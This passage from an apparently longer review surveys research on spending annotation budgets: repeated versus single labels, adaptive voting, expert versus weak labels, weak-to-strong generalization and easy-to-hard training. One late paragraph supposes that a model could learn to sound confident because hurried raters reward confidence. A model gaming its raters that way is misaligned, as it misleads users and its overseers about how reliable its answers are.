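Relabeling random cases gave lower scores, so the choice of cases matters. Still, Large Loss improved on plain single labels by only 0.1 to 0.7 points, which is close to or below the variation between runs. On the first two tasks, a statistical correction for label errors did slightly better without any relabeling. The best split on the sentiment task was 8,000 initial labels with 2,000 cases relabeled. Earlier proposals by Sheng and colleagues (2008) and Lin and colleagues (2016) retrain the model after each judgment to predict which relabeling would help most. Chen, Yu and Bowman estimate that doing this 12,000 times with a large model would take more than 30 years.

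A drawback of labeling each case once is that a developer can't measure agreement between judges, which is one of the usual ways to find careless ones. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan et al., 2017) presents an algorithm that compares each judge with the model instead. It trains a model on everybody's labels, estimates each judge's reliability from how often the judge disagrees with the model, and then retrains with those estimates. The paper proves that labeling many examples once is better when judge quality exceeds a threshold, and it tests the algorithm on images with both simulated and real crowd labels. A model trained on mostly bad labels would be a poor standard for assessing judges, so the method needs reasonably good labels to begin with.

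Covering more cases doesn't always have as clear an advantage when the judges are experts. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (Tschirschwitz, Benz and colleagues, 2023) studied tasks where experts draw boxes around objects in an image and name them. One dataset contained 15,000 chest X-rays, each labeled by three radiologists. A budget of 15,000 readings gave an average detection score of 13.4, whether it covered every X-ray once or 5,000 X-rays three times. Doubling the budget raised the score to 14.8 with two readings of every X-ray and 14.7 with three readings of 10,000. The total number of readings affected the score on this dataset far more than how they were divided among the X-rays.

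On the other dataset, of historical document pages, single labels did slightly better. Labeling 1,922 pages once gave 42.7, while labeling about half of them twice gave 41.1. Labeling all 1,922 twice gave 41.9, so a second label on every page did not help. The document annotators agreed with each other far more than the radiologists did, scoring 0.93 on a chance-corrected scale similar to Cohen's kappa. The radiologists scored only 0.29 on X-rays where at least one of them had marked something. Tschirschwitz and colleagues suggest that repeated labeling may help when annotators are inconsistent and the images vary a lot, though two datasets are too few to establish a rule.

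They also found that the choice of annotators could matter more than the number of labels per page. When they removed the group that had supplied 38% of the document annotations, the score rose to 44.1, higher than when they removed any other group. A developer who can identify such a group early may gain more by replacing it than by collecting extra labels to outvote it.

Depth can also mean collecting more information about a case instead of repeating the same judgment. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages*, trained a search model on queries paired with relevant passages. They kept the total number of relevant passages fixed and varied how many each query received:

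| Share of queries used | Relevant passages per query | Ranking score (MRR@10) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1 | 29.83 |
| 50% | 2 | 29.50 |
| 33.3% | 3 | 27.81 |
| 25% | 4 | 26.57 |

MRR@10 is higher when the first correct passage appears nearer the top of the ten best results. Halving the number of queries to label two passages for each lowered the score by only a third of a point, but going to four passages lowered it by more than three points. A different measure, whether the correct passage appeared anywhere in the top 1,000, hardly changed. An AI model produced all the labels, and measuring effort by the number of passages assumes that a second passage takes as much effort as the first. A person who has already read the query and several candidates might need little extra effort to mark another passage, which would make labeling several passages per query more attractive.

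### Spending extra judgments only where there is doubt

When the first two judges agree on a case, a third vote can't change the majority. A developer who asks a third judge only after a disagreement therefore gets exactly the same labels from fewer judgments. If judges are right 70% of the time, the first two disagree on 42% of cases, so the average falls from 3 judgments per case to 2.42. The 12,000 judgments then cover about 4,960 cases, worth 1,600 units instead of 1,290. Single labels are still better when preparing a case takes no effort, but the break-even preparation effort per case falls from the equivalent of about 1 judgment to 0.4.

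Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya (2024), in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget*, extend this idea to judges of different quality. They estimate each judge's accuracy from gold questions and use it to calculate the probability that the current label is correct. If the two answers to a yes-or-no question start out equally likely and two judges with 90% accuracy both answer yes, the probability of yes is 98.8%. If a judge with 90% accuracy answers yes and one with 60% accuracy answers no, it is 86%. The developer collects judgments until the probability that the label is correct passes a chosen threshold or the case reaches its maximum number of judgments.

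One simulation had a budget of 15,000 judgments and ten judges with accuracies between 80% and 100%. Collecting five votes on every case covered 3,000 cases with an error rate of 0.86%. The adaptive method, with at most five votes per case, covered 4,517 cases with an error rate of 0.83%. The reported average of 2.75 judgments per case would have covered about 5,450 cases, not 4,517, so one of the reported figures seems to be wrong. With less accurate judges, between 60% and 90%, the adaptive method covered 3,690 cases with an error rate of 9.3%, compared with 10.4% for five votes on every case.

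The simulated judges made independent mistakes at a fixed rate, as the method assumes. When real judges share mistakes, two matching verdicts justify less confidence than the formula implies. Kumar and colleagues work for Groundlight, a company whose service uses human labelers, and they compared the method with collecting five votes on every case, which is expensive. The simulation shows a cheaper way to get accurate labels, but whether a developer needs labels that accurate depends on the trade-off with coverage discussed earlier.

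The cap of five votes is a crude way to stop collecting votes on a hopeless case. Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, explain why some cases are worth giving up on. They describe each case by the share of conscientious people who would answer yes, and define the correct answer as the one most of those people would give. For the question "is the person in this photo an adult?", the share is near 100% for someone over 25, near 0% for a child under 15 and around 50% for someone close to 18.

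Suppose 55% of people would give the majority answer on a case. One vote matches that answer 55% of the time, and the majority of 101 votes matches it about 84% of the time, so the 100 extra votes add about 0.3 correct labels on average. The developer could instead take 50 cases that have one vote each, and on which 80% of people agree, and add two votes to each. Accuracy on those cases would rise from 80% to 89.6%, which adds about 4.8 correct labels.

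The developer doesn't know these shares in advance and has to estimate them from the votes. Chen, Lin and Zhou treat this as a sequence of decisions in which each vote updates the estimate for one case. Calculating the best sequence exactly becomes impractical with many cases, so they propose a shortcut. For every case, the developer calculates how much the chance of a correct label would rise if the next vote went the more helpful way, and sends the next judgment to the case with the largest possible rise. If every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start, the rule gives these values:

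| Votes so far | Chance the label is correct now | After the more helpful next vote | Possible gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 1–1 | 50% | 68.8% | 18.8 points |
| 1–0 | 75% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| 4–4 | 50% | 62.3% | 12.3 points |
| 2–0 | 87.5% | 93.8% | 6.3 points |

Under this rule, a case tied at 1–1 gets another vote before a case with a single vote. By 4–4, the case with one vote goes first, even though the tied case is still more uncertain. A case whose votes keep splitting therefore moves down the queue without the developer having to decide explicitly to abandon it.

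Their rule maximizes the number of correct labels and treats every case as equally important. If reviewers split 4–4 on whether a piece of code contains a backdoor, that is a reason to call in a better reviewer rather than leave the case at the bottom of the queue. Guidance on ambiguous cases may also help a model most. *Clean or Annotate* used disagreement between the model and the label as its signal, which can pick out clear cases with one careless label that are easy to fix. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) also proposed spreading a label budget unevenly, with some cases left unlabeled and others given one label or many, but it chose the cases for repeated labeling at random.

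### When disagreement is the information

The discussion so far has assumed that each case has one correct answer and that a dissenting judge is a source of error. For questions about offensiveness or safety, however, the developer may want to know what share of people object. The majority label loses that information, because a conversation is labeled "safe" whether 5% or 40% of people consider it unsafe.

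Measuring that share takes many judges. If the true share is 40%, an estimate from five people has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Getting within 10 points of the truth 95% of the time takes about 92 people. Adding more conversations doesn't make the estimate for each one any more precise.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) investigated how many items and how many raters per item an evaluation needs to tell a better AI model from a worse one. Few datasets have enough raters to answer this. One exception is DICES, in which 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. The researchers repeatedly drew items and raters from such datasets to create a reference panel and two artificial models. The better model's answers came from the same pool of human ratings as the panel's. The worse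 model's answers were the same, but with a fraction replaced by random ones. The researchers then looked for the smallest total number of ratings they needed to detect the difference reliably.

When random answers replaced 30% of the worse model's ratings, the results depended on what the evaluation compared:

| Dataset | What the evaluation compares | Total ratings needed | Best number of raters per item |
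|---|---|---:|---:|
| Conversation safety (DICES) | Most common answer | 5,000 | 40 |
| Conversation safety (DICES) | Full spread of answers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | Most common answer | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxic comments | Full spread of answers | 1,000 | 20 |

The spread measure in this table, which is the average gap between two distributions of answers, needed fewer ratings in total but more per item. On the toxic comments, the most-common-answer measure did best with a single rater per comment, which fits the argument for covering more items. On DICES, however, even this measure needed many raters. Evaluations usually collect three to five ratings per item, far fewer than were needed on DICES.

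With 1,000 ratings and 100 raters per conversation, an evaluation covers only ten conversations. This was enough to detect random errors scattered evenly over all conversations. It would probably not detect a model that behaves badly only in a rare kind of conversation, because the ten might include none of them. The "models" were resampled human ratings with errors added, so the right numbers of raters and conversations for comparing two real models could be different.

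Their study also challenges the simple formula's assumption that ratings are independent. A strict rater is strict about everything, so we learn less from 20 ratings by one person than from 20 ratings by 20 people. The toxic comments came in batches of 20, and the same group rated every comment in a batch. When Pandita and colleagues accounted for the batches, the number of ratings needed to compare most-common answers rose from 500 to 2,500. A developer who assumes independence when planning a study may therefore collect far too few ratings.

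Testing a reward model involves a similar choice between more prompts and more responses per prompt. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, asked which test set best predicts how good a language model will be after optimization against the reward model. They trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label error and treated each in turn as the true human preference. With a fixed number of noisy comparisons, using more responses per prompt improved the prediction for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. The benefit shrank quickly as the number of responses grew. For PPO, a common RL algorithm, there was no clear advantage. Best-of-n sampling depends on ranking several responses to one prompt, so it makes sense that a test with more responses per prompt would predict it better.

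Training a model to predict disagreement may require fewer repeated judgments of each case than measuring disagreement. Suppose 60% of people would choose A in each of 1,000 similar comparisons. One judgment per comparison would produce about 600 votes for A, and Bradley-Terry training could learn the 60% preference from the pooled votes. But the votes would look the same whether everyone is unsure and chooses A about 60% of the time, or 60% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. To distinguish these possibilities, the developer has to show the same person the same case again or track each person's judgments across many similar cases.

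## When are a few expert labels worth more than many cheap ones?

Developers can choose the quality of the labels they buy as well as the number. A *weak label* is a cheap, error-prone verdict from a hurried person, a non-expert or a small model. A *high-quality label* is an expensive, mostly correct verdict from an expert or a careful review. In experiments, weak labels worked best when the budget was very small, high-quality labels worked best when it was large, and a mixture worked best in between. The budgets at which the best choice changes depend on the label prices and on how much the model already knows about the task.

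### Three ranges of budget

Mallen and Belrose measured this trade-off on yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. The known answers served as high-quality labels, at an invented price of $1 each. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small language model, at $0.10 each. The researchers first trained this model on 8,000 correct answers per task so that it would do better than guessing. They left those answers out of the budget because the model stands in for a cheap labeler who already has some skill.

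They then trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the weak labels and then on different cases with high-quality labels. For each budget, they tried many ways of dividing the money between the two. Averaged over five tasks, buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best at $256 and $512, and buying only high-quality labels worked best from $1,024 up.

The table shows the best results on three of the tasks. The share of money is approximate because I calculated it from the rounded share of labels.

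| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak | Share of money spent on weak labels | Accuracy with two examples in each prompt | Accuracy with uncertainty sampling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 60% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 47% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% | 84% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 87% |

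With a budget of $257, the best plan is to buy about 1,220 weak labels for $122 and 135 high-quality labels for $135. Nine in ten labels are weak, but the money is split almost evenly. With a budget of $1,025, the best plan spends only about $42 on weak labels, so nearly all the money goes to high-quality ones.

The earlier formula $N(2p-1)^2$ can't explain this pattern. By that formula, weak labels that are right 70% of the time would give 1.6 times as much value per dollar as high-quality labels at every budget. It leaves out diminishing returns and shared mistakes. A small model tends to repeat the same kinds of mistake, and a larger model can learn them.

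The first few hundred weak labels push the model toward the correct answers because they are right more often than not. Once the model has learned most of what it can from weak labels, buying more of them helps little, and a high-quality label is worth its higher price. With a still larger budget, the developer can afford enough high-quality labels to train the model without any weak ones.

The same saturation appears when the price of weak labels changes. In a version of the experiment with an extra training term that rewards confident predictions, cutting the price from $0.10 to $0.01 per label raised accuracy from 69% to 75% with a $65 budget, but made no difference with budgets of $257 and $1,025. Raising the price to $0.50 had a larger effect, lowering the accuracy of the standard two-step method from 77% to 63% with a $257 budget.

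Putting two worked examples in every prompt improved accuracy by up to five points (see the $65 row), probably because the examples make it clearer to the model which task to perform. These examples can have weak labels, because their quality made little difference, while the quality of the training labels mattered a great deal. *Uncertainty sampling*, which means buying high-quality labels for the cases where the partly trained model is least confident, added two points at $257 and nothing at the other budgets in the table. That gain is small, since most of these accuracies vary by one to three points between runs.

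Cheap data can also be correct but come from a different source. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need* (2026) studied models that sort African-language news by topic. The cheap data was labeled news in other African languages. With it, the first 25 to 100 labels in the target language were as useful as several times as many labels without it. Once there were a few hundred target-language labels, the extra data lowered accuracy, and the paper recommends dropping it.

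Mallen and Belrose knew which of their labels were weak, but often a developer knows only who supplied each label. *REALM* (2026) presents a method that learns an expertise value for each annotator while it trains the model, so that labels from less reliable annotators have less influence. Recording each annotator's identity is therefore worthwhile even when nobody has tested the annotators.

### When only weak labels exist

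For some work, nobody can supply high-quality labels at any price. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by having small models label training data for much larger ones. The large models usually became more accurate than the small models that had labeled their data, an effect called *weak-to-strong generalization*.

They measured it by comparing three scores: the weak model's own score, the score of a strong model trained on its labels, and the score of the same strong model trained on correct labels. The *performance gap recovered* is

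$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on weak labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, then the PGR is 50%. A PGR of zero means the strong model did no better than its supervisor.

On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. A *confidence loss*, the extra training term mentioned above, lets the strong model keep its confident predictions when they conflict with the weak labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Mallen and Belrose did not find it particularly effective with their smaller models.

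The results were much worse for reward models. When Burns and colleagues trained large models to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Additional training on the text of the responses, without preference labels, raised this by 10 to 20 points. Much of the human attention in training goes into such comparisons, so developers should be cautious about assuming that the encouraging results from yes-or-no questions also apply to them.

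Buying more weak labels doesn't solve the problem. With unlimited weak labels, ordinary training would make the strong model imitate the weak supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, so PGR would be zero. In practice, some strong models improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes, even within the first pass through the data. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that, in its model of the problem, training on weak labels or on improved versions of them gives biased estimates of the right answer. Another procedure converges on the right answer in theory, but the paper calls for more work on methods that are practical for language models.

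*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) instead tries to use weak labels only where they are needed. It trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can answer correctly, and the strong model labels those itself. For the rest, the method uses weak labels after smoothing them across related cases.

Another result from Burns and colleagues suggests that a small number of expert labels could help decide when to stop training. On the language tasks, using correct labels to choose the best stopping point raised the PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end. They called this cheating, because in their scenario nobody has the correct labels. A developer who can afford some expert labels could set them aside for this purpose, although a small set would identify the best stopping point less precisely.

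The second result helps explain why training on weak labels first and high-quality labels second works. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original strong model. After the strong model was fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels seems to have made the right answers easier to read from the activations. This experiment didn't limit the number of correct labels, so it doesn't show how few would be enough.

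### Drawing out knowledge or teaching something new

A model can outperform the labels it learns from only if it gets the extra information from somewhere else, usually pre-training. Researchers distinguish between *eliciting* knowledge, which means getting a model to use what it has already learned, and *teaching* it something new. Mallen and Belrose think their tasks are mostly elicitation, because training on a few dozen or a few hundred examples often improved answers to unrelated questions, and those examples could hardly have contained the facts those questions required.

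Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make the distinction measurable. Just before the model trains on each label, they record how surprising the label is to it, in bits. A label to which the model gave a 50% chance costs 1 bit, and a label to which it gave an 87% chance costs 0.2 bits. They then subtract the average surprise $L$ of the finished model on new cases and add up the differences:

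$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the surprise at label $i$. The total, the *excess description length*, estimates how much useful information the model learned from the labels.

Suppose two models start by guessing, at a loss of 1 bit per label, and both finish at 0.2 bits after 1,000 labels. The first already has the knowledge and drops to 0.2 bits after 20 labels, so it absorbs $20 \times 0.8 = 16$ bits. The second has to learn the task and improves steadily over all 1,000 labels. Its loss averages 0.4 bits above the final level, so it absorbs 400 bits. The developer could have stopped at 20 labels for the first model and paid an expert for each one, but 20 labels would barely have improved the second.

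Before training, these two models look the same because both are guessing, so a developer can't tell from an initial test how many labels to buy. It is better to buy a small batch and see how quickly accuracy improves. Even this can mislead, because some of the early improvement may come from learning the answer format rather than the task. Donoway and colleagues use simple mathematical examples to show how learning the format produces this kind of early change.

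In *How Many Labels Does a Language Need*, a simple news classifier with no pre-training needed about 400 labels per language to reach 90% of its eventual accuracy. In earlier work that the paper cites, a large pre-trained model reached about 93% of its full performance from ten examples per topic. The two models have different maximum performance, so these figures compare how quickly they approach their own maximums, not how well they perform.

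At the extreme, elicitation may need no human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm in which a model labels a dataset and corrects labels that contradict one another. The model then repeatedly trains on part of the data and relabels the rest, to make the labels predict each other better. But labels can be consistent without answering the question the developer had in mind, so somebody still needs to check a sample. That check may be the best use of a few expert labels.

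### Do larger models need fewer labels?

If larger models contain more usable knowledge, they should need fewer labels to bring it out. Mallen and Belrose tested this with a yes-or-no version of MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Training on 256 or 1,024 high-quality labels did not reliably draw out what Llama-3 8B knew, but it drew out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the minimum for OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels were useful for that model.

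The GPT-4o-mini result doesn't isolate the effect of size. OpenAI had already trained the model to follow instructions, which may have made exam questions especially easy for it, while the Llama models had only pre-training. The fine-tuning service may also include improvements that outsiders can't see. GPT-4o-mini answered through its existing output layer, while the Llama models had to learn a new one. Mallen and Belrose call their scaling results weak evidence.

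*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) is a later study with much more data, though on a narrower kind of training. Wu and Wei trained probes to recognise things like false statements and harmful requests from a model's activations, using 20 models from five families and between 32 and a million labels per probe. They measured error as 1 minus AUROC, where AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect probe has an error of 0, and guessing gives 0.5.

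With more labels, the error falls from 0.5 toward a floor $F$ that depends on the model:

$$\text{error} = F + (0.5 - F)\,\frac{H}{H + N}$$

$N$ is the number of labels, and $H$ is the number needed to bring the error halfway down to its floor. For probes that detect false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, $H$ was 8,200 for the smallest model (half a billion parameters) and 240 for the largest (72 billion). With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.46 for the smallest model, barely better than guessing, and about 0.14 for the largest. Even with a million labels, the error for the smallest model only fell to 0.18.

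Across the family, $H$ was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of model size. A model four times as large therefore needs about half as many labels to get equally close to its own floor, so a developer with the same budget can spend about twice as much on each label. This fits Shlegeris's conjecture that developers of larger models should buy fewer, more expensive labels.

$H$ depends on the model's family as well as its size. At the same number of parameters, it was more than eight times as high in Qwen2.5 as in the newer Qwen3.5. A developer should therefore measure a few smaller models from the same family before buying labels for a large one. When Wu and Wei did this, they predicted the larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

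A probe reads a model without changing it, so these experiments measure how easily labels can be used to extract information the model already has. They provide little evidence about how many labels it takes to teach a new skill. The study also did not compare weak labels with high-quality ones, because its labels came from automatically constructed pairs of similar texts.

### Stretching 500 labels across 50,000 comparisons

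A developer can also use a small set of human labels to produce a much larger set of weak ones. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a linear probe on 500 human-labeled comparisons, using activations from the middle layers of a language model. They used the probe to label about 50,000 more comparisons, then trained the language model on those labels. The method is meant for groups whose preferences differ from the mainstream and who can't supply tens of thousands of judgments.

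On HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the probe matched the recorded human choice 58% to 62% of the time. That is almost as often as the people who labeled the dataset agreed with one another (about 63%).

To find out how many human labels the method was worth, they compared it with training directly on increasing numbers of human-labeled comparisons. Both versions used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An AI judge then picked the better response or declared a tie. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the probe method, which always had 500 human labels:

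| Model | Against 500 human labels | Against 1,000 | Against 2,500 | Against 5,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 14B | +18 | +6 | −21 | −21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | −6 | −26 | −39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11 | +6 | −18 | −36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3 | +6 | −13 | −32 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −3 | +2 | −32 | −47 |

For most models, training directly on human labels overtakes the probe method somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels. Gemma 3 4B is an exception, since the probe method only tied at 500 labels and was behind at 1,000. A developer who can collect several thousand human judgments would do better to train on them directly, at least with DPO on this dataset.

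Galatolo and Beloucif also report that 500 labels can compete with 50,000 under IPO, a related training method they found more tolerant of wrong labels. In a small test with human judges, Llama 3.2 3B trained with IPO on probe labels won 76% of comparisons against the same model trained on all 50,000 human labels. This is weaker evidence for the probe labels than it appears, because on the two other datasets they tested, the AI judge preferred IPO with random labels to IPO with probe labels for all five models. Label quality therefore can't be the main reason for IPO's results there.

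### Real prices and real mistakes

The ten-to-one price ratio in Mallen and Belrose's main experiment is invented, and it leaves out the cost of preparing a case. Suppose each case costs $1 to prepare, perhaps because an agent runs for several minutes. A new case then costs $1.10 with a weak label and $2 with a high-quality one, so the real ratio is less than two to one. That is close to the ratio in their experiment with $0.50 weak labels, where the best method used only high-quality labels at budgets of both $257 and $1,025. High preparation costs therefore favor expert labels, just as they favor repeated judgments.

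Expert labor can also make the ratio much higher. The hypothetical specialist from earlier costs about 86 times as much per judgment as Skywork's annotators at their most expensive. At a ratio of 100 to one, a plan in which 90% of the labels are weak still spends about 92% of its money on experts. The weak labels cost so little that the developer's main decision is how many expert labels to buy.

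Weak labels don't have a fixed quality either, because a labeler can spend longer on each case. *Escaping Collapse* (2025) gives a small model a fixed total number of attempts at a set of problems, and compares this limit to a fixed number of person-hours. When the set is smaller, the model can make more attempts at each problem and so maintain its accuracy on harder ones. People may not improve this way, since more time doesn't always help them find mistakes.

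Mallen and Belrose tested only tasks with yes-or-no answers. They note that training a model to write long responses or act over many steps may bring difficulties that classification doesn't. They also didn't test methods for exceeding 99% accuracy, because their datasets contain too many errors to measure it. For a safety check that must almost never fail, expert labels might matter more because they settle unusual cases, or less because the model already represents the task clearly.

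The biggest uncertainty is whether hurried people make the same kinds of mistake as small models. Burns and colleagues showed why this matters by creating sets of weak labels that were equally accurate but had different patterns of error. Random mistakes had little effect on the strong model, which became much more accurate than its labels. But when the mistakes followed a simple pattern, such as always falling on the longest questions, the model quickly learned to repeat them. In the most extreme test, they wrote the weak supervisor's answer into each question, which made it trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from about 20% to almost zero, or from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

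Human mistakes could be easy to copy in the same way. Large models learn from a lot of human writing, so they may be good at predicting what a hurried person would say. If raters prefer confident answers because checking them takes too long, a model could learn to sound confident, and thousands more labels from the same raters would reinforce that tendency.

A developer can look for such patterns before deciding how to divide the budget. Suppose experts relabel 200 weakly labeled cases and find 60 mistakes. If 45 of the mistakes fall in the longer half of the responses, the imbalance is very unlikely to be due to chance. More weak labels of the same kind would then teach the model to misjudge long responses, so the developer should use the expert labels on those responses or give the raters more time.

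## Should labels go to easy cases or hard ones?

Hard cases take longer to judge and often need an expert, so a developer who chooses them gets fewer labels for the same money. If a model trained on easy cases also does well on hard ones, the developer can avoid most of that expense. Some experiments support this idea, while others found that models learned most from the hardest examples. The results differ partly because researchers have used "hard" to mean different things.

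### What makes a case hard

A case can be hard for people to label. Labeling a graduate-level physics question requires a specialist and a lot of time, and the answer may still be wrong. Researchers measure this kind of difficulty by the school grade at which students could answer the question, an expert's rating, the number of reasoning steps in a person's solution, or the length of the question.

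A case can also be hard for models, whether or not people find it hard. The usual measure is the *pass rate*, the share of attempts that succeed. A developer can measure it by giving one model many attempts at the same question, or by giving many models one attempt each.

Finally, a case can be near the limit of a particular model's ability, so the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A question the model never gets right is harder, but the model may not be able to learn anything from it yet.

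Pass rates are misleading when different models have attempted different questions, because a question that only strong models attempted will look easier than it is. Item response theory, which exam designers use, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

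$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question in place of the second response, so a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. When every model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as a simple count of how many models got each one wrong.

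*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the recorded answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 AI models per dataset. Most of these estimates correlated only weakly with human measures of difficulty. The correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, and −0.08 for MATH, a collection of competition problems. However, the MATH questions all came from the top difficulty level, which leaves less variation to detect.

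Individual questions can be much harder or easier for models than their grade level suggests. For models, the hardest tenth of one dataset included a third-grade science question asking what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The easiest tenth of another dataset included a college question about classifying an enzyme.

### When easy examples are enough

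*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether developers could do without labels for hard questions. The researchers used GSM8K and three other question sets, which covered school science, high school and college science, and general knowledge. They divided each set into easy and hard questions, mostly by human measures of difficulty, gave Llama-2 70B either easy or hard examples to learn from, and tested it only on hard questions. In the main experiments, the prompt contained eight or ten worked examples. In others, the researchers trained a linear probe or fine-tuned the model on 160 examples.

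They compared the results using the *Supervision Gap Recovered* (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy-trained score} - \text{zero-shot score}}{\text{hard-trained score} - \text{zero-shot score}}$$

All three scores are for hard test questions, and the zero-shot score is the model's score with no examples. If the model scores 50% zero-shot, 58% with easy training and 60% with hard training, the SGR is $8/10$, which means easy training produced 80% of the benefit of hard training. The SGR is similar to the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong generalization, except that the labels are correct and the baseline is the model's own zero-shot score.

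With examples in the prompt, the SGR was between 70% and 100% for all six of the main comparisons. It was also high for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. The SGR was lower when the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions was larger. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

Some of these percentages are very imprecise, because when hard training adds only a few points, a small change in any score changes the ratio a lot. In the example above, an easy-trained score of 56% instead of 58% would cut the SGR from 80% to 60%. For school science questions sorted by grade, Hase and colleagues estimated an SGR of 96%, give or take 10 percentage points. Their estimate was 97% for college science, give or take 59 points, and 72% for general knowledge, give or take 93. The result is convincing for school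 science but much less certain for college science and general knowledge. The researchers also acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the test questions during pre-training.

Their explanation is that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, and that this doesn't depend much on how difficult the examples are. They also tried trivial questions in the same format as the test. Accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so the model was learning more than the answer format.

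### What easy labels save

Even if each easy example is less useful than a hard one, easy examples may be more useful per dollar. Hase and colleagues tested this by assuming that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. They trained probes on 10 to 320 examples and compared easy and hard sets with the same total cost. The easy set gave higher accuracy on hard questions in most comparisons.

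The two-to-one price is an assumption. The evidence offered for it is that the science collection had 1,143 high school questions and 603 college ones, but the number of questions in a collection is weak evidence of what each one cost to label. The real ratio may be much higher, since Skywork's annotators spent 30 times as long on some pairs as on others.

Hard cases also produce more labeling mistakes. In another experiment, Hase and colleagues added errors to the labels, at twice the rate for hard questions as for easy ones. Training on easy questions worked better when at least 10% of the easy labels, and so at least 20% of the hard ones, were wrong. Error rates like these are realistic. The researchers cite estimates that experts answer about 90% of questions correctly on MMLU, the collection of exam questions, and at most 72% on a set of difficult graduate-level science questions.

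They tested price and errors separately, but a real project is likely to face both. Suppose a budget of $3,200 buys either 320 easy yes-or-no labels at $10, with 10% errors, or 160 hard ones at $20, with 20% errors. The earlier formula, $N(2p-1)^2$, gives $320 \times 0.64$, or about 205 units, for the easy labels and $160 \times 0.36$, or about 58, for the hard ones. If the goal is to do well on hard cases, the easy labels are better value as long as a unit of easy data helps more than 28% as much as a unit of hard data. The formula is only a rough guide, but it shows that easy labels can be the better purchase even when much of their benefit doesn't carry over to hard cases.

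### Evaluators may generalize better than generators

A developer can use labels to train a model that writes answers or a model that evaluates them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu et al., 2024) argues that the evaluator is more likely to cope with problems harder than those it trained on, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In mathematics, a long solution also consists of small steps, many of which appear in easier problems, so an evaluator that has learned to recognize faulty steps may be able to find one in a solution it could not have written.

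The researchers treated levels 1 to 3 of the MATH problems as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained reward models on solutions to easy problems, with labels for individual steps as well as final answers. Then they had a language model write many solutions to each test problem and chose the answer by a vote, weighting each solution by its reward model score. This worked better than giving every solution an equal vote, and the advantage was larger on hard problems.

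They saw a similar benefit in programming. They used an evaluator trained only on introductory problems to choose the best of 16 programs for each interview-level problem, which raised the share solved from 6.0% with a single program to 10.7%. Part of the gain depends on the extra computing used to generate 16 programs instead of one.

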